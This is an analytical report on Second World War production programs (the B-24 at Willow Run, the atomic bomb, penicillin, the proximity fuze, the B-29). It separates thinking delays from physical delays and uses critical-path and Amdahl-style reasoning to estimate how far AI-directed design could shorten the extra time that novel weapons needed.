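# Thinking Time and Physical Time in Wartime Inventions, and How Much AI Design Could Shorten

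## Why new weapons took longer than proven ones

A wartime production ramp is the increase in output of a weapon or war material from the first order to deliveries that armed forces can plan around. The United States ran many of these ramps at once in the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt asked for 50,000 new military aircraft in May 1940, nineteen months before the country entered the war. American industry then had to find factories, tools, workers and metal for the aircraft, and also for tanks, ships, shells and drugs. According to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study of how car makers switched to war work, trucks and jeeps came mostly from converted civilian factories, while munitions needed entirely new plants, and aircraft, tanks and warships needed a mix of both.

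Most of these efforts set out to make something that already worked. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, reviews the war's large infrastructure projects and finds that all but the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, used known technologies. The Big Inch pipeline, which carried Texas oil east out of reach of German submarines, is typical. Engineers had developed wide, high-pressure pipe in the 1930s. The government awarded contracts in July 1942, and oil was flowing by February 1943. Rockoff cautions that such speed is no evidence that a project would go as easily if it had to develop its technology first.

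The pipeline had a *mature design*, which here means a product that use or testing has already proven, so a new factory only has to copy it. A *novel program* is a wartime effort to produce something that had no working design when the authorities approved the effort. The atomic bomb was a novel program, and so, in different ways, were mass-produced penicillin, the proximity fuze and the B-29 bomber.

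### A proven bomber in a new factory

The B-24 Liberator, an American heavy bomber, shows what copying involved. Its prototype first flew on 29 December 1939, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The Army Air Corps to World War II*. The *Chronology* in a history of Ford's Willow Run plant and its workers' housing records that the Army Air Corps sent the Ford Motor Company letters of intent for B-24 production on 21 February 1941, and that Ford broke ground for the Michigan plant on 18 April. Nine hundred people then worked night and day, seven days a week, to design the critical tooling, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. The bomber had 1,225,000 parts, and stamping them took more than 30,000 metal dies.

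Willow Run completed its first B-24 on 10 September 1942, almost seventeen months after groundbreaking, and took another eighteen months to reach full output. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing the bomber, so Ford had to rework its assembly line each time, which added expense and weeks of delay. In August 1943 the Army Air Forces confronted Ford over its repeated failure to meet the schedule. The plant reached its promised rate of about one bomber an hour in the spring of 1944. The *Chronology* puts the peak in March, while *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from the Michigan museum The Henry Ford, reports that two shifts built 453 aircraft in 468 working hours in April.

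Ford took nearly three years from groundbreaking to reach full-rate production of the B-24, even though the design was mature. According to Wanek, the auto industry had made no military equipment before 1939. But Ford did not have to test whether the design would fly.

### Four programs that began without a design

The atomic bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium in amounts nobody had ever made, and a way to set it off. In 1942, Roosevelt approved production of a bomb on 19 January, pilot plants on 17 June, and detailed plans for the production facilities on 28 December, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010).

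Penicillin, by contrast, already existed as a drug, but nobody could make it in bulk. A team at Oxford had injected a dying policeman with it in February 1941, and he improved until the supply ran out. The team grew the mold on the surface of a broth, at first in baths, bedpans and milk churns. Growing it submerged in a tank would suit a factory far better, but the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* explains that their strain yielded only traces that way. Two of the team took the mold to the United States in the summer of 1941, and that December the heads of four drug companies met government officials and agreed to pursue production.

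The proximity fuze is a small radio set fitted to an artillery shell. It sends out radio waves, picks up their reflection from an aircraft, and detonates the shell when the reflection grows strong enough, about 70 feet away. Its parts had to survive being shot from a gun. Military planners had long thought such a device out of reach, according to *APL and the VT Fuze*, a short history by Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that developed the fuze.

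The B-29 Superfortress was a bomber with pressurized cabins, remotely controlled gun turrets and a new and troublesome engine. The Army asked manufacturers for data on a long-range bomber in January 1940 and had a contract for two prototypes ready by the end of August. Ortensie's *“Battle of Kansas” and the Birth of the Superfortress* follows the aircraft from that contract to its first raids. History of War's *Boeing B-29 Superfortress* gives the exact dates of the prototype order and the first flight.

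| Program | Serious go-ahead | First working unit | Useful quantity | Months from go-ahead to useful quantity | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 19 January 1942: Roosevelt approves production | 16 July 1945: test in New Mexico | 6 and 9 August 1945: two bombs used | 43 | Gosling |
| Penicillin (US mass production) | December 1941: drug companies agree to pursue production | March 1942: first patient treated with US government-sponsored supply | June 1944: enough for the severe casualties of D-Day | 30 | American Chemical Society |
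| Proximity fuze | Mid-August 1940: project starts | September 1941: complete fuze works in a test firing | January 1943: first aircraft shot down, after production of 500 a day the previous autumn | 29 | Johns Hopkins APL |
| B-29 | 24 August 1940: prototypes ordered | 21 September 1942: first flight | End of April 1944: about 150 sent to Asia | 44 | Ortensie; History of War |

These dates are debatable. The bomb took 31 months instead of 43 if counted from the approval of December 1942. *The Discovery of Penicillin* dates the Oxford scientists' journey to America to June 1941, and counting from then would give penicillin 36 months instead of 30. "Useful quantity" is even more open to interpretation. Two atomic bombs qualified, but 97 B-29s in January 1944 did not, because only 16 of them were serviceable. Fuze production rose from 500 a day in the autumn of 1942 to more than 40,000 a day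 by the end of 1944, so an army that wanted fuzes for its field guns as well would pick a much later date than a navy defending a few ships in the Pacific.

Manufacturing could start before the first working unit existed, and invention could continue after it. The atomic bomb was used three weeks after the first atomic explosion, because most of the industrial work had to be done before there was anything to test. With penicillin the same interval was 27 months, and much of the inventing happened during it. Pfizer opened the first commercial plant for large-scale production in deep tanks on 1 March 1944, two years after the first American patient was treated.

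### The novelty penalty

The *novelty penalty* is the extra calendar time that a novel program needs to reach useful quantity, compared with a mature design given similar priority and resources. Written as a subtraction:

novelty penalty = T(novel) − T(mature)

Both times run from go-ahead to useful quantity.

The time spent building a new plant mostly cancels out in this subtraction, because a mature design needs a plant too. Ford's seventeen months from groundbreaking to first bomber count toward T(mature), so a similar construction time in a novel program adds nothing to the penalty. Some new kinds of plant were also built quickly. By Gosling's dates, the first plutonium production reactor at Hanford, Washington, took thirteen months from groundbreaking to start-up. Construction adds to the penalty when the new product needs more plant than an old one would, or when the builders have to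 wait for a design.

Preparations for manufacture sometimes began before a new weapon's design was finished. The Army ordered 250 production B-29s in May 1941, sixteen months before the first one flew, so that the two kinds of work could overlap. *A Case Study in Modernization* (Prichard, 2022) calls this step unconventional and risky, both then and now, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Development of the Boeing B-29* describes it as a gamble. When such a gamble works, factories are built during the months of design and add no time to the program.

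Subtracting the time proven weapons took from the time new ones took also removes some thinking time. The nine hundred tool designers at Willow Run were doing mental work on a proven aircraft, and better or faster designers might have brought out the first B-24 sooner. That would have shortened the time a proven weapon took, rather than the extra time new weapons needed.

The B-29 is the only one of the four programs with a counterpart similar enough to estimate the penalty by subtraction. It took about 35 months to go from the prototype order to the first production aircraft in July 1943, while Ford's Willow Run plant took about 19 months to go from letter of intent to its first B-24, which gives a penalty of 16 months. With later milestones, 44 months to the Army's first B-29 deployment and 37 to Willow Run's peak, the penalty is only seven months. That figure is surely too low, because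 the whole deployment was some 150 B-29s, and Willow Run at its peak could build that many B-24s in about nine working days. The 16-month figure is also uncertain, because early aircraft are a poor guide to when a factory becomes useful, and Willow Run was still missing its schedules a year after its first one. Ford was also learning to build bombers, which Boeing already knew how to do, and that probably lengthened T(mature) and made the penalty look smaller than it was. These dates support an estimate of something over a year, but not a more precise one.

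Penicillin and the fuze have no such counterpart. Being new may still have slowed them, even though their totals of 30 and 29 months are shorter than Willow Run's climb to full rate, because making a fuze is a much smaller job than making a bomber. The right comparison would be an ordinary fuze, or an established fermented product, going into a new plant with the same priority.

### Growth in output is a different measure

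The best-known recent figures on wartime ramps measure how fast production grew, not how long new weapons took. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a sudden shock raised demand for complicated physical goods. They compare the annual production multiplier, the factor by which output grows from one year to the next, before and after each shock. For American fighter aircraft in the Second World War, the multiplier rose from 1.25 to 2.8, which cut the time it took output to double from about three years to eight months. For American tanks it rose from 2.57 to 4.47, which cut the doubling time from about nine months to under six. For synthetic rubber it rose from about 1.0, meaning no growth, to 4.65. Across the cases they consider most comparable to robots, including the recent surge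 in drones for the war in Ukraine, the multiplier rose by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.2.

A multiplier of this kind can only be applied to something already being produced. No atomic bomb existed until July 1945, so no growth rate can describe the three and a half years before that. Rubber comes closest to a new industry, but its chemistry was already known. According to Rockoff, the German firm I.G. Farben had invented the molecule that the government chose, and the American company Standard Oil had worked out how to scale up the laboratory process. The committee that chose the molecule reported in September 1942, and Standard Oil's plant for a key ingredient was running by May 1943.

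Growth figures can mislead about invention because they leave out the work done before production rose. American penicillin output grew 79-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 (a unit is a measure of the drug's strength), a larger increase than any in Epoch AI's table. Before that, researchers had searched for better molds and for ways to get air into a tank without filling it with foam. Judged by the growth figure alone, penicillin would look like the easiest production increase of the war.

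The distinction matters for forecasts of how fast industry could grow with AI in charge, because they often start from the wartime record. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary engineers and managers throughout, and say they do not model an expansion directed by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. One commenter on the online post *How quickly could robots scale up* takes the wartime ramp-up as the pace of a world run by people, and guesses that superintelligence would achieve the same growth about five times faster.

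Novel programs can help test such guesses because they contain the most work of the kind that AI would speed up. Faster thinking could have saved many of the extra months if people spent them working out what to build, but far fewer if they spent them on test firings, waiting for late engine parts and slowly accumulating plutonium, at least with the same design and plants.

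## Telling thinking delays from physical delays

One way to find out how many of a program's months were spent on thinking is to ask whether each wait would have been shorter if the people involved had thought faster, with the same materials, workshops, money and plan. If so, the wait was a *cognitive delay*, and if it would have lasted just as long, it was a *physical delay*.

Some delays are easy to classify. The Hanford reactors made plutonium slowly, and engineers who thought ten times as fast would still have had to wait for it. The wait for tool designs at Willow Run was just as clearly a thinking delay.

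Other delays combine thinking and physical work, so they have to be split first. One example is a *test cycle*, a round of designing, building, testing and redesigning. If a team spends two weeks redesigning a fuze, three weeks building samples and one day firing them, faster thinking would shorten only the two weeks of redesign. Even then, the whole program might not finish earlier, because other work done at the same time may take longer.

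A *decision delay* is time lost because those in authority did not act on available knowledge. It needs its own class because it is neither a physical delay, since a committee can approve a budget without any materials, nor a thinking delay, since nobody is still working anything out.

| Class | What people are waiting for | Would faster thinking shorten the wait, with the plan unchanged? | Example |
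|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | An explanation of how something behaves | Yes | How much uranium-235 a bomb needs |
| Design | Drawings, calculations, specifications | Yes | Tooling for Willow Run |
| Decision | Permission, money or priority | Sometimes | Roosevelt's approval of the bomb |
| Testing | The result of a trial | No | Test firings of the proximity fuze |
| Material supply | Enough of an ingredient or part | No | Engine parts for the B-29 |
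| Construction and tooling | Plants, machines and dies | No | The reactors at Hanford |
| Production time | Output to build up | No | Plutonium for the first bombs |

Every "no" in the table holds only if the plan stays the same. A better idea might lead to a plan with fewer tests or a smaller plant, which is a different kind of saving.

### Insight, grind and the returns to intelligence

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar distinction in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He breaks the bomb down into its prerequisites and describes two things that a prerequisite can require. *Insight* is the ability of highly talented individuals to make sudden progress, for example through a theoretical breakthrough. *Grind* is steady progress made with large amounts of money or lower-skilled labor. He treats the two as ends of a continuum.

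Ord also grades the prerequisites by difficulty, partly by comparing how the American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese programs fared. Almost any major power could complete an easy step in less than a year. Some failed at a medium step or were held up by it for years. A hard step took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort. An extreme step took many years of scientific inquiry worldwide, or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

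These grades cannot show whether faster thinkers would have helped, because "extreme" covers two different kinds of difficulty. Physicists missed fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, for four years, which fits the first half of the grade's description. Separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium fits the second half because it took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget.

Insight and grind come closer to cognitive and physical delay, but they describe the kind of effort a step needs, not what would have shortened it. Routine calculation and drafting are grind by Ord's definition, because many people of ordinary skill can do them, yet AI could still speed them up. Work that needs insight can also sometimes be delayed by a lack of equipment. German physicists worked out in 1940 that plutonium should be usable in a bomb, then failed to find any because they lacked a strong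 enough source of neutrons, the particles that set off fission.

Spending is also a poor guide to time. Ord puts all the scientific work at only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, but warns that this figure understates how much the project depended on insight. Scientists were cheap to employ, but no country could have found many more of the best ones during the war.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes very capable AI and examines what would hold it back. Economists talk about the marginal returns to labor or capital. For example, an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence the same way, and suggests five factors that limit what more of it can do.

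The first factor is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow and hardware runs at a certain pace, and experiments often have to follow one another, which covers much of what the table calls testing and production time. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is that some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. The fourth is constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the behavior of governments, which are the closest on the list to decision delay. The last is physical laws, which no amount of intelligence can change.

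Amodei expects most of these limits to be firmest in the short run. Over a longer period, AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces slow animal experiments, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. In this report's terms, the plan stays fixed in the short run, and better thinking changes it in the long run. Some readers thought he overstated the limits. One person replying to him online did not see how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks were impossible to speed up or get around. Another granted that AI might still have to run many experiments in sequence, even if it learned far more from each, but expected robots to make the experiments much faster.

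### Cases that are hard to sort

In the spring of 1940 American physicists wanted to know whether uranium-235 could sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. A bomb needs a chain reaction driven by fast neutrons, because with slow ones the metal blows apart before much of it has reacted. The physicists could not find out without samples enriched in uranium-235. One laboratory instrument of the time would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram, according to Gosling. The group at Columbia University working toward a reactor had a milder version of the problem. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* quotes the group's leader, George Pegram, who wrote in August 1940 that accurate measurements were not easy without large quantities of material.

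This was a material-supply delay, because faster physicists would have waited just as long. But not everything had to wait for the material. In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated on paper how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and the amount was small enough to make a bomb look feasible. A government could decide to pursue the bomb based on that estimate, before anyone had a sample to measure.

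A machinist may cut a difficult part correctly by feel but be unable to explain to a newcomer how. The newcomer learns by spoiling parts, each of which takes time on the machine. Thinking faster between attempts would save him very little, so the delay is physical if speed of thought is all that improves. It is partly cognitive if he could learn more from each spoiled part, because he would then need fewer attempts. An engineer could also redesign the part so that cutting it takes no special feel, but that changes the plan.

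When a test fails and nobody knows why, each repeat takes physical time, but the number of repeats depends on how good people's guesses are. It is worse when a test goes wrong and nobody notices. British and German physicists both measured how well graphite would slow the neutrons in a reactor. Both got the wrong answer, perhaps because their samples were impure, and gave up on graphite. Ord thinks the right answer should not have been very hard to find, but once physicists had the wrong one, they saw little reason to measure again. The Americans later corrected the British. The Germans never discovered the error and had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. Measuring again would have taken only modest physical work, so most of the time they lost counts as a delay in understanding.

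### The report in the safe

The manager who leaves a report unread was a real person, Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. He chaired the Uranium Committee, which Roosevelt set up in October 1939 after Albert Einstein warned him by letter that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. The committee first met on 21 October, and on 1 November it recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. Gosling dates the first government money, $6,000, to February 1940. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940.

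In June 1940 the committee came under a new National Defense Research Committee, headed by the science administrator Vannevar Bush. For security reasons Bush barred foreign-born scientists from membership, which kept out refugees such as Leo Szilard, who had helped Einstein draft his letter. By early 1941 the physicist Ernest Lawrence was pressing for faster work, and Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The reviewers reported on 17 May that a bomb was possible at some point, but certainly not before 1945. They discussed only a bomb using slow neutrons, which would not have worked. A second review, on 11 July, included no promise of immediate applications.

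The British had got further. Their MAUD Committee, set up in spring 1940 to study whether a nuclear weapon was possible, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion with fast neutrons. It thought existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, which could be ready in about two years.

Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied to the report. *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence*, a history page from the government's Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, dates his visit to August 1941. He met Briggs and found that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man had put the reports in his safe", as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017). Briggs had not shown them to his committee. Oliphant went instead to Lawrence, who helped get his message to Bush.

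This looks like a pure decision delay, but the dates limit how much of it Briggs can have caused by leaving the report in the safe. By Gosling's account, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's successor at the research committee, received a draft of the British report through their London office in mid-July, before Oliphant arrived. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. Even if Briggs caused all of the delay between those dates, it was less than three months. The museum dates the report to March 1941, which would make the delay about seven months, though most of that would fall before the draft reached Bush.

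Conant also needed persuading. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him telling colleagues in September 1941 that he had argued for shelving the uranium project for the rest of the war. Hearing plans for a definite weapon changed his mind.

In the third review, unlike the first two, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) set out specifically to consider an explosive reaction in uranium-235. Bush forwarded it to Roosevelt on 27 November and received his approval on 19 January 1942. The wait for approval probably delayed the work little. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* records that Bush had already put people in charge of the main lines of work, and that Lawrence received $400,000 on 18 December.

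Almost 27 months passed between the Uranium Committee's first meeting and Roosevelt's approval. How much of that was decision delay depends on whose knowledge counts. If British knowledge was enough, the delay began in 1940, when Frisch and Peierls made their estimate. American officials had been in touch with the MAUD Committee since that autumn. If the Americans had to understand the estimate themselves, most of the 27 months counts as time spent on understanding rather than deciding.

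Historians disagree about when the Americans understood that a bomb would require fast neutrons. Gosling writes that this was already known by the time of the uranium-235 experiments of early 1940. Ord writes that the American program missed it for two years, until the British explained it. The review of May 1941 supports Ord, at least about the people who wrote it. Doubt extended beyond administrators to scientists such as Enrico Fermi, who was leading the reactor experiments at Columbia and saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. Most of the delay therefore looks like a failure of understanding that better contact with the British could have corrected much earlier. The clear decision delay, when Washington had the answer and nobody acted on it, lasted only months.

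All of this happened before the go-ahead of January 1942, so it is not part of the 43 months the bomb then took, or of the novelty penalty. It may still have delayed the bomb by a long time. Wellerstein (2013), in *Would the atomic bomb have been used against Germany?*, argues that when the bomb was ready depended mainly on when serious work on producing it began. If the Americans had been convinced in 1940 instead of 1941, he writes, the first device might have been ready in July 1944 instead of July 1945. He sees no reason they could not have been, since British scientists had already reached that conclusion.

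In *Bez roznětu*, a Czech study of how the bomb's history might have gone differently, Ulvr (2024) considers it improbable that the bomb could have come even a few months earlier. He points out that the Manhattan Project used both the earlier British findings and the British scientists themselves. He also argues that the Americans did take the bomb seriously in 1940, since uranium research was already receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars by that July.

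The argument about money is weak. By Ord's figures, the Americans spent $15 million during their three years of minor commitment and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Ulvr's point about the British findings is stronger. Starting a year earlier saves a full year only if every later task can also start a year earlier, and some probably could not have. Chemists at Berkeley did not identify plutonium until February 1941, and showed in May that it was more likely to fission than uranium-235. A committed program would have sped up that research, and Ord notes that American physicists had already worked out from theory alone, in May 1940, that the element should work in a bomb. So an earlier commitment would probably have saved some months, and a year looks like the upper limit.

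### Would AI remove a decision delay?

*AI-directed design* means that AI does the research, calculation, engineering design and test planning, while people and machines do the physical work. It would probably have shortened the American delay. Bush was willing to act, but he wanted evidence that uranium would matter in the coming war, and two reviews had given him none. The British report contained specific plans, and within three months he was discussing them with the president. Its central argument rested on theory, so AI that knew the physics of the day might have written something similar in 1940. AI could also have checked the British calculations in much less time than the third review took. This may have mattered because, according to Ord, governments hesitated to commit when nobody could tell them whether the bomb would take years or decades, and if they spent too little they would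 lose everything they had put in.

Better analysis might not have shortened the delay. Briggs locked the report in his safe instead of passing it on, and he could have done the same with a better one. It also mattered who had written the report. According to Gosling, its writers had high credibility with Bush, Conant and the president. AI would have to earn that kind of trust before a government spent heavily on its advice. Better foresight can also discourage people from pursuing something that would work. Ord suggests that if the Americans had known from the start how hard it would be to detonate plutonium, they might well have abandoned it, although it worked very well in the end.

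AI would probably remove the part of a decision delay caused by missing or doubtful analysis, which seems to have been the larger part in the American case. The rest would remain as long as people still have to approve the work, and AI-directed design does not remove their power to do so.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Someone who thinks faster reaches the same conclusion sooner, while someone who thinks better may reach a conclusion that others would have missed. Amodei separates speed from quality in describing the AI he has in mind. He expects it to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and to work at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. It could also run as millions of copies, which is a third property.

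The tool designers at Willow Run needed only more speed, because they knew what they had to draw and there was a great deal of it.

The discovery of fission depended much more on better thinking. Fermi's team split uranium atoms in 1934 but believed they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the atoms might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and had little influence. The chemist Otto Hahn did not discover fission until December 1938. Lise Meitner and Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks, and once the news was public, three groups of physicists saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Taking Noddack's suggestion seriously might have saved up to four years, while thinking ten times as fast after Hahn's discovery would have saved a few weeks.

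A fast thinker can sometimes make up for a missing idea by trying many ideas and discarding the bad ones. This works best when calculation alone can identify the bad ones. When each idea needs its own experiment, the experiments take most of the time. Correcting the German graphite error required only one more measurement, but somebody first had to doubt the old one.

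## Why faster design does not shorten a program in proportion

How much time faster thinking would have saved depends on which delays were thinking delays and where they fell in the schedule. A large program has many teams working at once, and a design team that finishes early saves the program no time if the factory is not ready for its drawings.

### The critical path

In 1957 Morgan Walker, an engineer at the chemical company DuPont, and James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, devised a way to find the jobs that determine when a project finishes. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) starts from a list of every job and the jobs that must come before it. Planners work forward from the start date to calculate the earliest time each job can begin, then backward from the finish date to calculate the latest time it can end without delaying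 the project. A job's *slack* is the time between those two dates minus the time the job takes.

A job with no slack is critical, because any delay to it delays the whole project. The critical jobs form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish, called the *critical path*, which is the longest chain of dependent tasks. According to *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989), Kelley and Walker first called it the "main chain", and the developers of a separate method, PERT, came up with "critical path".

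The first real test was a $10 million chemical plant that DuPont was about to build. The planners divided it into 393 jobs, of which only about a tenth were critical. Of 156 deliveries of designs and equipment, seven were critical, and DuPont's regular schedulers had overlooked three of those. Kelley and Walker calculated that the company could gain two months for 1 percent more in direct costs by speeding up only the critical jobs. DuPont did not run the project to their schedule, so nobody found out whether the saving was real. The company did use the method for maintenance shutdowns at its Louisville plant, and Kelley and colleagues report that it cut the average downtime there by about a quarter.

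Until then, managers who feared a delay had usually added workers to every job. Walker calls this "commonplace and stupid", since most of the money went to jobs that had time to spare. Similarly, AI-directed design would speed up all design work, including drawings that nobody was waiting for.

### The speed-up formula

The *speed-up factor*, written s, is how many times faster the cognitive work gets done. The time along any one path is then

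path time = sum of physical times + (sum of cognitive times ÷ s)

and since the program needs all its paths finished,

program time = the longest path time.

Decision delays go in with the physical times here, because faster thinking does not reliably shorten them.

If the whole program is a single chain, one number is enough to describe it. Let c be the cognitive share, meaning the fraction of the chain's original time that went on thinking. The physical part, 1 − c, stays as it was, and the cognitive part shrinks to c/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

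speed-up of the program = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If half of a program's time goes to cognitive work, doing that work ten times as fast makes the whole program 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking could only double the program's speed. The *physical floor* is the time the program would take if all cognitive work were instant and the physical plan were unchanged.

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl of IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against connecting many processors as the way to build faster computers. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers ran were housekeeping, which had to be done in sequence. He thought a specialized machine might cut this housekeeping in half but could hardly cut it by two-thirds. The remaining housekeeping would limit the machine to five to seven times its old speed, however many processors shared the other work.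 His paper contains no equations, so the formula is a later statement of his argument.

A standard objection to Amdahl's law is that people with a more powerful computer take on bigger problems. In a note printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel points out that the sequential part can become negligible when the problem grows with the machine. The objection applies less to a weapon program, because an army that needs a first bomb does not want a bigger program. But designers with time to spare could do more calculations and perhaps need fewer trials, which would change the physical plan that the formula holds fixed.

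### One invented program, arranged three ways

The difference between the total time and the novelty penalty is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a new weapon needs a special material, which only a new plant can make. The program has seven tasks:

| Task | Months | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the weapon | 10 | Cognitive |
| Trials | 8 | Physical |
| Redesign | 4 | Cognitive |
| Design of the plant | 3 | Cognitive |
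| Construction of the plant | 18 | Physical |
| Production of the material | 7 | Physical |
| Assembly | 2 | Physical |

A mature design needs only the last three tasks, which take 27 months. How long the new weapon takes depends on when work on the plant can begin.

If work on the weapon and the plant can proceed separately, the program takes 30 months, because designing and building the plant and making the material take 28 months and assembly takes another two. The weapon's design, trials and redesign take only 22 months, so they could run six months late without delaying the program. If the plant has to wait for the first design, the program takes 40 months. If it also has to wait for the trials and the redesign, all seven tasks must be done one after another, and the program takes 52 months.

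Now let the cognitive work go ten times as fast, so that s = 10:

| When the plant can start | Total before (months) | Total after | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, separately from the weapon | 30 | 27.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| After the first design | 40 | 28.3 | 13 | 1.3 |
| After trials and redesign | 52 | 36.7 | 25 | 9.7 |

The penalty for novelty falls by a much larger percentage than the total time. When the plant starts after the first design, saving 11.7 months shortens the 40-month program by 29 percent and the 13-month penalty by 90 percent. A proven weapon would also have needed most of those 40 months. So a forecast that AI would barely shorten wartime programs can be consistent with one that AI would remove most of the delay caused by novelty.

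If the plant starts after the trials and redesign, faster design also shortens the total by 29 percent, because cognitive work takes up almost the same share of the critical path, about a third. But the penalty falls by only 61 percent, leaving 9.7 months, eight of which are trials. Even with instant thinking, the program would take 35 months and the penalty would be eight months. In this example, how much of the penalty remains depends almost entirely on whether the trials are on the critical path.

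Beyond a certain point, faster thinking saves little additional time. As long as the critical path stays the same, speeding up thought by a factor of s saves the cognitive months on that path multiplied by (1 − 1/s). Doubling the speed saves half of those months, a tenfold increase saves nine-tenths, and a hundredfold increase saves 99 percent. For the 52-month program, going from ten to a hundred times human speed, the range Amodei expects, saves only about another month and a half.

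The example favors mature designs because it assumes that a copied weapon needs no new plant design. The work of Ford's tool designers at Willow Run shows that this is often wrong. If the mature design also needed the three months of plant design, and AI sped those up too, the three penalties would be 0, 10 and 22 months before AI, and 0, 1 and 9.4 months after. There is then no penalty for AI to reduce when the plant can start at once, but the other two results hardly differ from those in the original example.

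Treating durations as fixed is a more serious simplification. Kelley and Walker left open how to measure which jobs are critical when nobody knows how long the jobs will take, as in a novel program. Suppose the trials take 16 months instead of eight, while the plant goes ahead separately. At ordinary speed, the weapon is ready for assembly in month 30, two months after the material, and the program takes 32 months. With thinking ten times as fast, the weapon is ready in month 17.4, well before the material, so the longer trials do not delay the program. Faster design can therefore prevent delays even when it does little to shorten the planned schedule.

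The speed of the physical work also affects which path is longest. If builders could finish the plant in 10 months instead of 18, the material would be ready in month 20 and the weapon in month 22. Design, trials and redesign, which previously had six months of slack, would now be on the critical path. Kelley and Walker likewise found that more and more jobs became critical as they shortened their schedules. Programs that build fast therefore tend to gain more from fast design.

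### Budgets are a poor guide to time

A program's spending is not a reliable measure of its cognitive share, c, because c is a share of time. Ord's figure for scientific work is 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. If that figure were used for c, with s = 10, the formula would give a saving of about three months out of the 43 from Roosevelt's approval to Hiroshima.

But 8 percent is a share of the money, and there is no reason to expect it to match the share of the time. Suppose each month of cognitive work in the invented program costs $1 million and each month of physical work costs $10 million. The total cost is $367 million in all three arrangements, because it does not depend on the order of the tasks, and cognitive work accounts for less than 5 percent of it. The order does affect the schedule, so cognitive work makes up a tenth of the critical path when the plant can start at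 once and a third when the plant has to wait.

By Ord's account, the three years of minor commitment took up nearly half of the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first working bomb, but used less than 1 percent of the money.

The construction figures are also a poor guide to how long the work took. Ord attributes about two-thirds of the spending to building the facilities and one-third to operating them. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, cites a breakdown from the official history that puts "plant" at 73 percent. The history does not define the term, and he guesses that it includes large one-off purchases as well as construction. In both breakdowns, the money went to several huge sites that were built at the same time. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the uranium plants, cost about three times as much as Hanford but did not necessarily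 take three times as long. Construction also took two-thirds of the person-years, but person-years don't measure elapsed time either, since a thousand builders working for a month use as many as ten physicists working for more than eight years.

The 8 percent is also an imprecise measure of thinking. It matches the sum of two entries in the accounts, one for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and one for research and development. In Wellerstein's breakdown, plant makes up half of the Los Alamos entry and 91 percent of the research and development entry. The engineers who designed the factories were presumably paid from the factories' budgets, so their thinking is counted as construction. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* notes that the annual cost of each facility is apparently unknown, so we can't trace when each site spent its money.

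Wellerstein uses the accounts to show what a country needed to build a bomb at all, and they work well for that purpose. About 80 percent of the money went on plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium, and he concludes that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. In his view, Germany was never close to a bomb because it never reached the industrial stage. But estimating how many months better physicists would have saved requires dates.

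### Buying time with money

Wartime managers could shorten a critical path by spending more money, even if nobody thought faster. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recalls three methods from a 1962 book on weapons development by Scherer and M. J. Peck. Managers could put more talent on the work, though each addition helped less than the last. They could also start a later step before they had learned everything they could from an earlier one, or try several approaches at once. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He was partly right, because a slow program has to cover overhead for longer.

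In the invented program, starting the plant after the first design instead of after the redesign saves 12 months, and starting it at once saves another 10. The total of 22 months is more than the 15.3 months saved by thinking ten times as fast when the plant waits for everything. But the two savings overlap. Once the designers work ten times as fast, starting the plant at once saves only 9.4 months, because little design time is left to avoid. Eight of those months would have been spent waiting for trials. AI would therefore make the gamble of starting early less valuable, except where starting early avoids a wait for tests.

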